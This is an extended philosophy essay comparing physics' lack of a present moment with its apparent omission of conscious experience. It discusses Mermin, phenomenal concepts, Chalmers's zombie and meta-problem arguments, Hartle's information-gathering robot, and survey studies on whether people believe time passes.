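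Ismael (1999), in *Science and the Phenomenal*, gives the example of sitting at the corner table of a café. When she sits there, being "here" is the same thing as being at the table's coordinates on her map, even though she could know she was here without knowing the coordinates. She uses this to resist arguments against identifying properties of experience with physical properties. In *Responses to Symposiasts*, she lists "this is what it is like to taste pineapple" as a self-locating thought, alongside thoughts about what time it is now.

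The comparison is most persuasive when we can predict from the description itself what its users can't learn from it. Suppose a town council puts identical maps in ten shop windows, with no dot to show where the viewer is. Anyone who knows this can predict that a stranger can't work out from the map alone which window they are looking into, because the map is the same in all ten. A timetable that stays on a station wall all week is similar. A full history of the station, with no moment marked as present, would include one traveller reading the timetable on Monday and another reading it on Friday. It follows from this history that neither can learn from the timetable what day it is, which explains why they need something else, such as a clock or a newspaper.

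### Mermin's two mistakes

Mermin agrees that people have confused a diagram with what it represents, but he doesn't conclude that the present is only a mark that readers add to it. He regards his experience of the present as a primitive fact, though an eminent physicist who heard he was writing about the puzzle assumed he would explain why we all have that illusion. According to Mermin, two mistakes have made physics seem to have no place for the present.

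People use science to organise their own experience, so science has a subject as well as an object. One mistake, habitual among physicists, is to leave out the subject. The other is to take the space-time diagram for reality. Real events are extended and complicated, and real clocks are bulky objects. Replacing them with points in a four-dimensional space is a brilliant simplification, but anyone who forgets that it is a simplification comes to think their life takes place in the diagram, and then can't find the present there.

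Mermin thinks it is obvious where the present belongs once we correct these mistakes. At any moment I can draw my past as a curve that ends at my present, and as my watch advances I have more to record, so the curve grows. Some philosophers object that a moving present would need a second kind of time to move in. Mermin replies that they are confusing time with clocks, and that the only rate involved is that of my watch compared with my biological rhythms.

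This leaves the question of how different people's presents are related. Events too far apart for light to connect them can't affect each other, so it makes no difference whether two people count them as sharing a present. Mermin's only constraint is that when two people are together, a moment that is present for one must be present for the other. He finds it unimaginable that a conversation happening now for me could be only a memory for you.

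His test case is a pair of twins. Alice leaves Bob at home, flies to a nearby star at 4/5 of the speed of light, turns round and flies back at the same speed. If Bob's watch has advanced ten years when she returns, relativity implies that hers has advanced

10 × √(1 − (4/5)²) = 10 × 3/5 = 6 years

According to Mermin, the twins' presents coincide at the reunion even though their watches differ by four years, because each twin's present advances at the same rate as that twin's own watch. (If it didn't, people could sense that they were moving uniformly, which relativity rules out.) Alice's present has advanced six years and Bob's has advanced ten, and both have reached the reunion.

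The example shows that relativity fits with how we experience meeting people. But someone could suppose that the twins' presents advance by equal amounts, so that Bob's has only reached his sixth year when Alice's reaches the reunion. The watch readings are consistent with this, but it violates the principle that people who are together share a present, which Mermin takes from experience. The twins also share a present when they say goodbye, and a physicist can't tell from a diagram showing both meetings whether Alice has left yet. Mermin would say that anyone who uses the diagram does so at some moment and knows which moment it is. That is true, but the user knows it from experience and not from the diagram, as van Fraassen's argument would lead us to expect.

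Ridley (2014), in *Classical and quantum framing of the Now*, complains that Mermin still concedes too much to the diagram. Bergson, who discussed time with Einstein at a meeting in Paris on 6 April 1922, objected to this way of treating the present as a point on a line. He thought people are conscious of a duration in which past and present merge, with a hint of the future. Mermin allows that an experience of the present lasts at least many milliseconds, so he could reply that the point is another simplification.

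### Price's charge of chauvinism

In 2013 the philosopher Huw Price criticised the quantum theorist Mermin, without naming him, for saying in a 2009 talk that people construct the past to explain the evidence they have now, and that nobody should take it literally. Price wrote that this "chauvinism of the present moment slides easily into solipsism". Mermin replied that his account is explicitly about many subjects who communicate with each other, and that no solipsist would bother to ask how their presents are related.

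*Making Better Sense of Quantum Mechanics* (Mermin, 2018) gives a fuller reply. All experience is private, but my experience includes what other people say and do, and this is very strong evidence that they have experiences as immediate as mine. Mermin assigns this conclusion a probability of 1, meaning that he would bet his life on it, not that a law of nature guarantees it. Through language, people work out what their private worlds have in common, and from this they build the world of science together.

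This answers the charge of solipsism but not the charge of chauvinism, which is about times rather than people. Mermin says a moment ceases to be the real state of affairs as it recedes into memory, and he believes this is what Price objects to. Mermin could treat past moments as he treats other people, because his memories are strong evidence that yesterday was once as immediate as today. But then each moment is present relative to itself, which is close to what B-theorists believe. If he won't do this, he needs a reason for favouring people over moments. He might say that other people are still around and yesterday is over, but a B-theorist would reply that "over" just means "earlier than now".

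### One property, two kinds of concept

If Mary learns more than which state she is pointing at, as Chalmers argued, then a "you are here" mark is not enough to explain the case of experience. Many physicalists therefore appeal to *phenomenal concepts*, the concepts we form of an experience by having it. They argue that these concepts have unusual features that explain why there seems to be a gap between brain and experience, and that a purely physical creature could have such concepts. Proponents of this argument, called the *phenomenal concept strategy*, disagree about what the unusual features are.

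The classic source is a 1990 paper by Brian Loar, who compared phenomenal concepts to recognitional ones. A hiker may recognise a certain sort of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany, while a botanist thinks of the same cactus in theoretical terms. The hiker recognises the cactus by a further property, such as how it looks, but Loar held that we recognise pain by the pain itself.

David Papineau once likened phenomenal concepts to quotation marks, with the form "the experience: ___", where an actual or imagined experience fills the blank. He revises this account in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, partly because Mary can presumably think, truly, that she is *not* having that experience now. But he still holds that thinking about an experience in this way involves some version of the experience. Balog (2012) argues in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* that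 when a person thinks about a pain they are feeling, the pain is literally part of the thought, and that this is why the thought is about pain. By contrast, it doesn't matter what a thought about water is made of, as long as it is connected to water in the right way.

In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet take the crucial feature of phenomenal concepts to be *conceptual isolation*, meaning that no amount of reasoning with other concepts will show whether a phenomenal concept applies. The concept a person expresses by "*this* experience" is isolated in this way, but the concept of red is not, because we revise our judgments about which things are red in light of what we know about surfaces and lighting.

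If this is right, we can explain three puzzles about experience without positing a second property. Mary can't deduce what seeing red is like because she lacks the concept, and when she acquires it, she has a new thought about a fact she already knew. Zombies are conceivable because a person can go through the whole physical description of a duplicate and still think, without contradiction, "but it might lack *this*". Physical explanations of experience seem unsatisfying because they leave out the concepts people use to ask for them.

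Papineau also explains why many people who have never heard of Mary feel that the mind must be something extra. Reading a scientific account of pain doesn't hurt, so the account seems to leave the pain out. In one sense it does, but it can still be *about* pain, just as we can think about measles without catching it. On Loar's explanation, people expect a direct grasp of a property to reveal what it consists of. Their direct grasp of pain doesn't reveal it to be physical, so they conclude that it isn't.

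Heal, in *Minds, Brains and Indexicals*, finds neither explanation convincing, because similar thoughts about the body don't mislead anyone. I can feel the arrangement of my teeth with my tongue in a way no dentist can, but I'm not tempted to think it is anything more than an arrangement of teeth. If I sit in the lotus position and think "this position", my thought uses the position itself, which a description of crossed legs doesn't. Yet nobody infers that the description is about something else. Someone with a trained eye can recognise a painter's style without being able to analyse it, and will still accept that an analysis is possible.

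A physicalist could reply that thoughts about teeth and postures aren't isolated. I already know that what my tongue feels has a shape, and that dentists describe shapes. This reply depends mainly on isolation, so a physicalist has to show both that a physical system could have isolated concepts and that having them is enough to put someone in Mary's position.

### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no feature of our concepts could both have a physical explanation and explain what he calls our *epistemic situation*. That term covers which of our beliefs about experience are true, how well justified they are, and whether they are substantial or trivial. Let P again be the complete physical truth about the universe, and let C be the claim that people have concepts with whatever special features the physicalist has chosen. Chalmers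 asks whether we can conceive of P without C, that is, of zombies that lack those features.

1. If we can, P does not explain C.
2. If we can't, zombies have the special features too. But zombies do not share our epistemic situation, so C does not explain it.
3. Therefore, either P does not explain C or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

Chalmers assumes here only that when some facts fully explain others, we can't conceive of the first facts holding without the second. He doesn't assume that whatever is conceivable is possible.

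If a physicalist says that phenomenal concepts directly acquaint us with the nature of our experiences, this would explain what Mary learns. But we can conceive of a zombie that lacks this acquaintance, so the physicalist has only replaced the gap between the brain and experience with one between the brain and acquaintance. Chalmers thinks that explaining the new gap by features of our concepts of concepts would lead to a regress or a circle.

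Suppose instead that the special feature is one an engineer could build. A machine goes into an internal state N and forms a representation of the type "that state: N". If the engineer replaced N with another state that did the same job, we wouldn't expect the machine's knowledge to change. It could know that it was in *this* state, but not what the state was like. Chalmers thinks a zombie Mary would be in the same position when she left her room. She would gain some abilities and could point to her new state, but she wouldn't discover what Mary does, because she would have no experience to learn about.

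### Would a zombie know as much as we do?

Carruthers and Veillet deny that zombies know less than we do. When someone on Earth and their counterpart on Twin Earth both say "water is refreshing", they are both right, but about different liquids. Similarly, when zombie Mary says "so this is what it's like to see red", she is talking about a perceptual state that has no feel, and what she says is true. She learns as much as Mary does, but about something else. Chalmers had anticipated this reply. He says that when we conceive of a zombie, we conceive of a creature whose inner life is much poorer than ours, not one whose inner life is different but just as rich, and that a zombie therefore has much less to know. Carruthers and Veillet answer that the important thing zombies lack is feeling, not knowledge.

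They go on to imagine a zombie Chalmers who does philosophy. His concepts of his own states are isolated too, so he can conceive of a physical duplicate of himself that lacks *this*, and he will think there is an explanatory gap. His isolated concepts can explain why he thinks so, but experience can't, because he has none. Since the real Chalmers has concepts that work the same way, Carruthers and Veillet conclude that these concepts, and not his experience, explain why he finds zombies conceivable.

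This explains well what Chalmers thinks and says, but it explains what he *knows* only if the zombie's corresponding beliefs are also knowledge, which is the point in dispute. Carruthers and Veillet reply that the strategy was meant to show that zombies and the explanatory gap are not evidence against physicalism, not to explain experience itself. They believe it also makes a fully physical account of experience the most reasonable one, but a successful defence of physicalism doesn't by itself establish that.

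Papineau accepts both sides of Chalmers's dilemma. Phenomenal concepts involve experiences, which we can think about either phenomenally or in physical terms, so we can think about the concepts in both ways too. If Chalmers finds a new gap between the brain and phenomenal concepts, Papineau explains it exactly as he explained the old one, and he would do the same for any further gap. His explanation would also apply to zombies, but this doesn't bother him because he thinks any physical duplicate of a person would have to be conscious. A silicon machine that functions just as a person does is a harder case, since it might really lack experience. Papineau answers that the machine would be related to its own states as we are to ours, and could point out that we lack something it has.

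Balog concedes more, accepting that there are two gaps in explanation. If we describe phenomenal concepts in physical terms, physics can explain them, but the description does not explain the special way in which we know our own pains. If we describe them as containing felt experience, they do explain this, but we can't derive them from physics. Balog says that both descriptions may still be of a single fact. Anyone who infers two facts from the second gap is assuming that a gap in explanation shows a gap in the world, which physicalists reject. But physicalists have to assume that a purely physical world with experience in it is conceivable, and their opponents reject that. Balog calls this a stalemate.

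Balog once hoped for more than that. In *Illuminati, zombies and metaphysical gridlock*, she restates her earlier argument, in which a zombie Chalmers gives the zombie argument in a world where physicalism is true. His premises seem as good as the real Chalmers's, but his conclusion is false. She inferred that conceivability can't be a reliable guide to possibility. She now thinks her argument refutes the version of the zombie argument in which "conceivable" means only that nobody could rule something out by reasoning, but not a version that uses a more demanding notion.

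The zombie argument was supposed to refute physicalism, so a stalemate helps the physicalist more than the dualist. But a stalemate also means that phenomenal concepts show only that one property would be enough to produce a gap in our thinking, not that there is just one property.

### When is an omission harmless?

A walking map without contour lines leaves out the hills, even for somebody studying it at home who has no need to find their own position. If the map had a note saying that the surveyors couldn't measure height, we could predict from the note that walkers won't know how steep the path is, but the map would still leave out the hills. By contrast, somebody at home who has a street map and a list of where everyone is standing is missing nothing if the map has no "you are here" dot.

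This suggests that an omission is harmless if it meets two conditions. The full description should predict that a person inside the world it describes would lack the information. It should also leave nothing to learn for an onlooker, who isn't trying to find their own place in that world. The walking map predicts the ignorance but leaves the onlooker with something to learn, so explaining why people lack some information isn't enough to show that nothing is missing.

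The absence of the present passes the part of the test about prediction, as the travellers at the station illustrate. The history of the station marks no moment as present, yet it implies that neither traveller can learn the day from the timetable. A-theorists and B-theorists disagree about whether an onlooker who knows when each traveller reads the timetable has anything left to learn, just as they disagreed about the professor's meeting. Mermin would probably reject the question, because he thinks that every description belongs to some user at some moment, and the onlooker is supposed to have no such moment.

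The test therefore removes one reason for believing the A-theory, though it doesn't refute it. People know what time it is and can't find this out from physics alone, but we should expect this if there is no objective present. An A-theorist needs some other reason to think that the onlooker is missing a fact.

The parties disagree about both parts of the test when it is applied to experience. Physicalists such as Papineau say that a full account of Mary's brain would predict that she can't form the concept of seeing red until she sees it. Chalmers accepts that a physical account could predict that Mary can't get from her beliefs about brains to beliefs about experience. He denies that the account predicts a lack of *knowledge*, because it would apply equally to a zombie Mary, for whom there is nothing comparable to know.

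As Chalmers pointed out, the onlooker also seems to have something to learn. A physicalist replies that an onlooker who has never seen red lacks only a concept, which they would acquire by seeing something red. But an onlooker who has seen plenty of red things and knows every physical fact about Mary may still wonder whether the state of her brain is *this* experience, some other, or none. According to Chalmers, when they find out, they learn something about the world that the physical facts left open. Papineau would say that they learn only that two concepts refer to one thing.

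The absence of the present can therefore pass the test without a further theory of the present, but the absence of experience passes only if experiences are brain states. The comparison with maps was supposed to make that claim easier to believe, but it already depends on it.

### Nothing missing, or never a full account?

Even when an omission belongs to the model, people draw opposite conclusions from this. A B-theorist can say that the block universe accurately depicts everything that happens, so nothing is missing and a user only has to find their place in it. Mermin says that the block universe was only ever a tool for organising experience, so its lack of a present is no evidence that the present is an illusion.

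People disagree about experience in a similar way. Papineau holds that physical and phenomenal concepts can refer to the same states, so physics need not leave any of them out. But someone who thinks theories are only models can equally say that a model represents some features of a thing and ignores others, and that physics ignores experience. Russellian monists take a view of this kind. *Précis of The Situated Self*, by Ismael, begins with a quotation from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who was sure that science cannot solve the riddle of how each of us is both a particular human being and a conscious point of view.

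Each conclusion needs a premise that the comparison with maps doesn't supply. To conclude that nothing is missing, one has to show that the physical description is complete apart from its users' locations and ways of thinking. The conclusion that physics was never a full account requires showing that what it leaves out belongs to the world, and not just to a user's relation to the description. Balog thinks that if anything can settle the matter for experience, it will be comparing the two views as whole theories, by how simple they are, which fundamental laws they require, and whether they can explain how a pain makes someone pull their hand away.

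## Can physical processes explain why we believe in a present and in experience?

When Einstein worried that physics cannot describe the present, Carnap replied that psychology could in principle explain how people experience time, but he left that explanation to psychologists. Callender (2020), in *The Now Illusion*, attempts an explanation of this kind. He assumes that relativity is right about time and asks why creatures in a relativistic world would think of time as flowing. Illusionists similarly ask why a purely physical creature would be convinced that it has experiences no physical account can explain. If these questions have good answers, our conviction that there is a present, or that there is experience, is weaker evidence than it seems.

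### A robot with four memories

The physicist James Hartle (2008), in *The Physics of 'Now'*, describes a robot that would have some use for the word "now". It watches a stack of cards whose top card changes from time to time, and it has four memory registers, P₀ to P₃. At regular intervals, it erases the image in P₃, moves each of the other images along by one register, and stores a new image in P₀. If it takes one image of each card, the registers fill up like this:

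| Card on top | P₀ | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | e | d | c | b |
| f | f | e | d | c |
| g | g | f | e | d |

The robot uses these images in two processes. The first, which Hartle labels U for "unconscious", goes through the registers and updates a simplified model of the surroundings. The model might include the locations of food and predators, and rough rules such as "things fall down". The second, C for "conscious", combines this model with the image in P₀ to predict what will happen next and decide what to do. The older images affect the robot's decisions only through the model.

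Everyday words describe the robot quite well. The image in P₀ is its present, and the images in the other registers are its memories. It forgets the image in P₃ when it erases that register. Hartle identifies the flow of time with the movement of information into and out of the register that C uses. He avoids what he calls the "treacherous issue" of whether the robot is conscious, and says a purely mechanical description could replace the word "conscious".

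This fits into a block universe. The robot's life is a line through spacetime, and P₀ contains some image at every point on that line. The robot therefore has a present at every point, just as every row of the table has an entry under P₀, and no row is marked as current. Hartle concludes that "present" describes how the robot handles information. He estimates that each present lasts about a tenth of a second for a person, roughly the shortest gap at which people can tell two flashes apart.

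The model also explains why the robot remembers the past and has to predict the future. Light from an event arrives only after the event, so the robot never receives an image of a future event. Erasing a record increases entropy, so the robot's memory has to run in the direction in which entropy increases around it. To make a robot remember the future for a day, an engineer would have to reverse the motion of every molecule and photon within about 20 billion kilometres.

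### Robots with a different present

Hartle imagines robots with different wiring to argue that the laws of physics don't dictate this arrangement. In a "split screen" robot, C uses the newest image and one older image, both equally vivid. An "always behind" robot uses only an older image, so it answers questions about what is happening now with out-of-date information, and has something like premonitions of what it has already recorded. A "no schema" robot has no simplified model and consults every image equally. In an earlier paper, *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History*, Hartle wrote that he knew of no physical reason why a device couldn't focus as much on records from an hour ago as on the latest ones.

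Hartle doubts that such creatures would evolve. To catch a fly, a frog needs to know where the fly is and how fast it is moving. Knowing where it was ten seconds ago is of little use, because the laws of physics are local, so what happens next depends mostly on what is nearby in space and time. If the motion of objects depended on where they had been at some fixed earlier time, a split-screen frog might do better. Hartle conjectures that any small creature governed by local laws will divide its experience into past, present and future, and points out that observation could in principle test this.

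Gruber and Smith (2018), in *An Experimental Information Gathering and Utilization Systems (IGUS) Robot*, tried to turn a person into one of these robots with a virtual-reality headset and a chest-mounted camera. A split screen confused the wearer, so they built a version that switches between the live scene and a recording. Seven participants watched an experimenter lay out three rows of dominoes. While the experimenter laid out the third row, they pressed a button and saw a recording of the second, in which they could look around. All seven agreed that seeing it again was as real as the first time and that they seemed to be "there".

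Gruber and Smith take this to support Hartle, but it does so only slightly. The replay was the newest thing to reach the participants' eyes, so in the model's terms the headset put an old scene into P₀ and left the wiring unchanged. Even a real split-screen robot would not refute the A-theory. An A-theorist can agree that the laws of physics don't require anyone to represent the present correctly, and say that a robot that represents two presents is wrong about at least one of them. The model's strength is that it explains, without appealing to an objective present, why something with the usual wiring would say "now".

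### Why everyone seems to share a present

People also assume that their present is everyone's. Relativity doesn't provide a single shared present, but Hartle shows that creatures like us could hardly notice. He gives three conditions for a group to agree on what is happening now. Interesting things around them must change slowly compared with the length of one present. The members must move slowly relative to one another, compared with light. And light must cross the distance between them in much less time than one present lasts. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so two people in the same town easily meet the last condition.

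When the conditions fail, there is no shared present. Hartle imagines a newsreader in a galactic empire who wants to present "The Galaxy Today", although the latest reports from the edge of the galaxy have taken 60,000 years to arrive. GPS satellites have a similar problem because light takes far too long to pass between them for a system that locates things to within a few metres, so their engineers had to adopt a definition of simultaneity.

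In *Time Lost, Time Regained*, Callender adds that the brain contributes to our belief in a present. If a person snaps the fingers of both hands, a metre apart, observers in relative motion can disagree about the order of the snaps only if they occur within about three billionths of a second of each other, a gap too small for anyone to notice. The lag between sight and sound is larger because sound travels much more slowly than light. But the brain processes sounds quickly and can shift visual and auditory signals towards each other in time, so that a voice seems to match the speaker's lips.

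This matching can go wrong. Callender describes PH, a retired pilot who, after a small stroke, began to hear people speak before he saw their lips move. The two seemed simultaneous to him only when the voice came more than 200 milliseconds *after* the lip movements. But the McGurk illusion, in which seeing lips make one sound changes the sound a person hears, was strongest for him when the voice came more than 200 milliseconds *before* the lip movements. Different parts of his brain apparently matched sights and sounds differently, so even one person may not have a unified present.

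The brain can also change the order in which we perceive events. In a 2016 experiment that Callender cites, people watched three objects, one of which began to move before the event that should have caused its motion, but they reported seeing the cause first. *The three-second "subjective present"*, a critical review, finds that the brain combines information over many different timescales and that no duration is special, although many psychologists have thought that the present lasts about three seconds. Hartle's single register is therefore a considerable simplification.

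In *The Subjectivity of the Present*, Callender argues that a brain mechanism that combines signals over time explains such findings better than sensitivity to a single universe-wide present. An A-theorist could reply that the brain detects the real present imperfectly, just as it estimates durations imperfectly. But we know roughly how people detect durations, which leave traces in clocks and bodies. According to Callender, nobody has shown how an objective present would affect the senses, which is a problem for anyone who argues from experience to a real present.

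*The Common Now* (2007) asks why people believe in a "now" that is independent of minds but not in a "here" of that kind. The speed of signals may explain this. Five people at a table are in different places, and each can see that the others' "here" is not their own, but their presents match as closely as any of them can tell. People naturally attribute what everyone agrees on to the world, and what varies from person to person to the individual. If light took a minute to cross the table, the five might think of "now" much as they think of "here".

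### Do people believe that time passes?

Philosophers on both sides have usually assumed that almost everyone believes in a moving present and feels time passing. Psychologists and philosophers have recently begun to test this assumption. In *Is Our Naïve Theory of Time Dynamical?*, Latham, Miller and Norton (2019) recruited US residents online and described six universes to them. Time passes in three of these, which correspond to presentism, the growing block and the moving spotlight. The other three, in which time doesn't pass, are a B-theory universe, one where time has no direction, and one whose moments have no order. The participants answered true-or-false questions about each universe and then chose the one most like ours.

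The main result was that about 70% chose a universe in which time passes. Education and familiarity with science made no detectable difference. The same authors and others have since asked people to choose between only two universes, and the results are less consistent:

| Study | Universes on offer | Chose one in which time passes |
|---|---|---|
| Latham and colleagues (2019), experiment 1 | Three of each kind | 66% of 344 people |
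| Latham and colleagues (2019), experiment 2 | Three of each kind | 73% of 334 |
| Latham and colleagues (2020), experiment 1 | Presentism or the B-theory | 45% of 213 |
| Latham and colleagues (2020), experiment 2 | Growing block or the B-theory | 65% of 164 |
| *Temporal Dynamism and the Persisting Stable Self* | One changing present or the B-theory | 50% of 115 |

These figures leave out people who failed the comprehension questions, often a third or more of the sample. Someone choosing at random would pick a universe in which time passes 50% of the time. The majority in favour of passing time is therefore real in some studies but modest, and it disappears when the alternative to the B-theory is presentism. The descriptions are also hard to follow. Only 80 of the 535 people in the first experiment understood all six, although 75% of those 80 chose a universe in which time passes.

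### Do people feel it passing?

What people believe about time may differ from how it seems to them. In *An Empirical Investigation of Purported Passage Phenomenology* (2020), Latham, Miller and Norton ran two experiments, with 321 and 327 US residents. They asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I can feel time passing" and "It feels like time is whizzing towards me", on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. They also included a negative version of each statement and reversed its scores. The positive statements averaged 4.7 and 5.0 in the two experiments, but the negative ones averaged only 4.3 and 4.1 after reversal.

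Between 31% and 51% of participants strongly agreed with each positive statement, and between 23% and 43% strongly rejected each negative one. *Temporal Dynamism and the Persisting Stable Self*, a later study from the same line of research, summarizes the evidence as showing that about 40% of people strongly agree that time seems to pass and about 60% agree at least weakly.

If people believe that time passes because they feel it passing, those who report the feeling most strongly should be the most likely to believe it. But in one of the two experiments, people who chose the B-theory universe agreed slightly more with statements about time or the self moving (4.9 on average) than people who chose presentism (4.6). The other experiment found no link.

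Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring people's beliefs about the experience of time*, got a much more emphatic answer from 429 adults, about half of them online and half at public science events. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 100. 83% agreed that they feel time passing and 78% that they see it passing, and the most common answer to both was complete agreement. The researchers also asked what it means for time to pass. Of the 358 people they could classify, 73% reported experiencing time's passage and preferred an A-theoretic description of it, such as things moving from the future into the present and then into the past. Another 20% reported the experience but preferred a description that a B-theorist could accept, such as "Different things happen at different times".

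The wording explains part of the difference. "I feel time passing" is a plainer claim than "time is whizzing towards me", and when Latham and colleagues used almost the first wording, 72% and 81% agreed at least weakly, which is close to Shardlow's figure. The quality of the answers may explain more. In Shardlow's study, 84% of people who answered both versions of the "feel" statement did so consistently. In the studies by Latham and colleagues, people who agreed with the positive statements were hardly more likely than others to reject the negative ones (the correlation was 0.17 in one experiment and about zero in the other). Latham and colleagues suggest that people tend to agree with whatever they read and that the experience itself is ambiguous. Careless answering would produce the same pattern, so Shardlow's results are probably the better guide to what people say.

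They are a less certain guide to what people mean. One of the two descriptions that Shardlow and colleagues counted as A-theoretic is "What time is 'now' changes", but a B-theorist can accept this too, since people who say "now" at different times refer to different times. Everett, Latham and Miller (2023), in *Locating Temporal Passage in a Block World*, found that even if our world were a block universe, people's ordinary concept of time passing would apply to something in it that doesn't depend on minds. If so, many people who say that time passes aren't endorsing the A-theory.

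Experiments have given little support to explanations of why people believe that time passes. *Temporal Dynamism and the Persisting Stable Self* tested the idea that people imagine an unchanging self that travels through time. Participants who thought they had an unchanging core were no more likely to believe that time passes or to report that it seems to. Those who believed in a soul reported a slightly stronger feeling that time passes, but were no more likely to believe that it does. The study also reports that experiments have not supported the suggestion that people believe time passes because they think of the future as open. It adds that A-theorists need an explanation too. If people believe that time passes because they perceive it passing, it is puzzling that between 30% and 50% believe that it doesn't.

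Hartle's model avoids this difficulty because it explains something more basic, the use of "now" to guide action. Everyone uses "now" this way, and his robot would too. The further belief that one moment is objectively present may depend on language, education or how a researcher phrases the question.

### The meta-problem

Hartle's robot offers a physical explanation of why we believe in a present. The hard problem would need a similar explanation of our beliefs about experience. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, gives the name *meta-problem* to the task of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. People say that experience is hard to explain, that it can't be physical, that Mary learns something when she leaves her room, and that a duplicate of them might lack experience. Chalmers counts the meta-problem as one of the easy problems because saying these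 things, or being disposed to say them, is behaviour, and a mechanism in the brain could in principle account for all of it.

Chalmers had suggested such a mechanism in *The Conscious Mind*. A system that sorts fruit by colour may have access to the result of its processing, that this apple is red and that one is green, but not to the processing itself. If asked how it can tell, it can only answer that the apples look different, and it cannot analyse the difference further. Chalmers had already argued in 1987 that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and be puzzled about it.

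David Armstrong offered another diagnosis in 1968, based on a stage trick. A performer covers a woman's head with a black cloth in front of a black background, and the audience can't see her head and get the impression that she doesn't have one. Armstrong thought that people make the same mistake about their minds. When they look inwards, they aren't aware of anything physical, and they conclude that they are aware of something that isn't physical.

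Solving the meta-problem need not remove the hard problem. Chalmers believes that experience is real and that explaining our judgments about it would leave it unexplained. But he expects a solution to be useful to everybody, because whatever produces reports of experience is probably closely connected with experience itself. Frankish, who gave illusionism its current name, holds instead that once scientists explain why people seem to have special non-physical properties, nothing will be left to explain. Dennett compared how the mind appears to its owner with the "user illusion" of a computer screen, whose icons make the machine easy to use but don't show how it works. Chalmers rejects illusionism but says he would be an illusionist if he were a physicalist.

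He thinks the best case for illusionism is a *debunking argument*:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about experience that doesn't involve experience.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. Therefore, our beliefs about experience are not justified.

If someone believes a house is haunted because it creaks at night, and then learns that the creaks come from pipes contracting as they cool, they no longer have that reason to believe in a ghost, though there might still be one. Similarly, the debunking argument shows at most that we have no good reason to believe in experience. To conclude that experience doesn't exist, an illusionist has to add that we shouldn't believe in things without a reason.

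Many physicalists can reject the first premise. If pain is C-fibre firing, an explanation that mentions C-fibres does involve pain, under another name. The argument threatens dualists more, especially those who think experience has no effects. These dualists have to accept that people would say the same things about experience if they had none, as Chalmers's zombie twin does, so they need to reject the second premise. They can say that the pain itself justifies a person's belief that they are in pain, whatever caused the belief. An illusionist will answer that the explanation also covers our confidence that we are directly acquainted with pain.

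### Isn't an illusion already an experience?

The most common objection to illusionism is that it refutes itself. When a straight stick looks bent in water, there is still an experience of a bent stick. Similarly, if experience were an illusion, there would have to be an experience of having experiences, so at least one experience would exist. In an exchange with Dennett, John Searle argued that we can't make the usual distinction between appearance and reality for consciousness, because the appearance is the reality.

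Illusionists reply that "seems" has two meanings. In one sense, a stick seems bent when someone has a certain experience, and Frankish agrees that experience can't be an illusion in that sense. In the other sense, it is enough that something represents the stick as bent or that someone is inclined to judge that it is. A faulty fuel gauge represents an empty tank as full, and nobody thinks the gauge experiences fullness. According to Frankish, introspection misrepresents brain states as having indescribable inner qualities, and the illusion consists of this misrepresentation and its effects on what people think, say and feel inclined to do.

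This answers the charge of contradiction, but the view is still hard to believe. Illusionists can call the state that makes a person with a toothache wince, complain and call the dentist "pain", but they have to say that it only seems to have the painful quality Chalmers is talking about. Chalmers and many others are more certain that pain has this quality than they could be of any premise in an argument against it. Illusionists expect this certainty because they think the illusion is convincing. But their opponents' theory predicts the same certainty, so illusionists can't show that it is misplaced just by predicting it.

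### Is the hard problem only a philosopher's problem?

Both sides have usually assumed that people outside philosophy also find experience hard to reconcile with physics. Chalmers thinks so, but he called it an empirical question, and in 2018 he knew of no experiments on whether people find zombies conceivable or what they think Mary learns. The nearest evidence was a 2010 study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, in which ordinary people were much more willing to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain, though philosophers treat both as experiences. Sytsma and Machery concluded that most people don't have the general concept of experience that the hard problem is about.

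Chalmers replies that "see" can refer to a function, such as telling colours apart, while people more readily take "pain" to mean a feeling. On this reading, the participants attributed the function to the robot but not the feeling. He adds that people could lack a general concept covering both colours and pains and still find a particular experience puzzling, for instance by wondering whether other people see red the way they themselves see green.

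Later studies support the sceptics. Sytsma and Eyuphan Özdemir extended the robot study across cultures in 2019 and again concluded that the philosophers' concept of experience isn't widespread. In 2021 Rodrigo Díaz tested more directly whether people think experience resists physical explanation, and concluded that this intuition isn't widespread either. In the same year, Eugen Fischer and Sytsma found that people judged a physical duplicate of a person differently depending on whether it was called a "zombie" or a "duplicate". They suggest that the word "zombie" makes readers think of the mindless creatures of horror films, even when they know it has another meaning here.

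That is a good reason to distrust quick reactions to the word. It is a weaker objection to the argument from conceivability, which depends on what remains conceivable after careful reasoning and also works with a duplicate who sees one slightly different shade. The wider result creates a problem for illusionists as well as for Chalmers. If introspection presents everyone's brain states as something non-physical, most people should at least be receptive to the hard problem. If they aren't, the intuition may come from a way of thinking that philosophers teach, in which case an explanation of the intuition would have to include that teaching.

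### Which belief has more to lose?

A physical explanation of why people say "now" requires them to give up very little of what they believe. When Hartle's robot has card e in P₀ and reports that e is on top now, its report is true or a fraction of a second out of date. A B-theorist rejects only the further claim that one of the robot's moments is objectively present, and if Everett and colleagues are right, ordinary people may never have made that claim. Illusionism requires a bigger revision. An illusionist can accept "I have a toothache" as a true report of a state that makes people wince, but most people who say it would be surprised to learn that the hurting, as they think of it, did not exist.

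The explanation of our belief in a present is also more complete than the explanation of our belief in experience. Hartle's design is simple enough to build, and anyone who follows it can see why the robot would treat its latest image as special. The meta-problem still had no agreed solution when Chalmers wrote about it in 2018. The first premise of the debunking argument is therefore a prediction about future science, although anyone who thinks that physics can explain all behaviour will find it hard to deny.

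Someone who believes in a present or in experience can claim to be directly aware of it. But awareness of the present is the same at every moment, as the case of Perry's professor showed, so it can't help to show that any one time is special. Awareness of pain changes when a toothache stops, which makes it more plausible that beliefs about experience respond to something real. This doesn't settle what they respond to, because a brain state changes too, and an illusionist will say that the beliefs respond to that.

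A-theorists may object that Hartle assumes the passage of time when he describes information moving from register to register. On their view, nothing could move unless time passed. A B-theorist will say that this movement, like any other change, consists only of the registers holding different images at different times. Hartle's explanation therefore can't persuade someone who rejects that account of change, but everyone else can use it to explain why we talk about an objective present without assuming that there is one.

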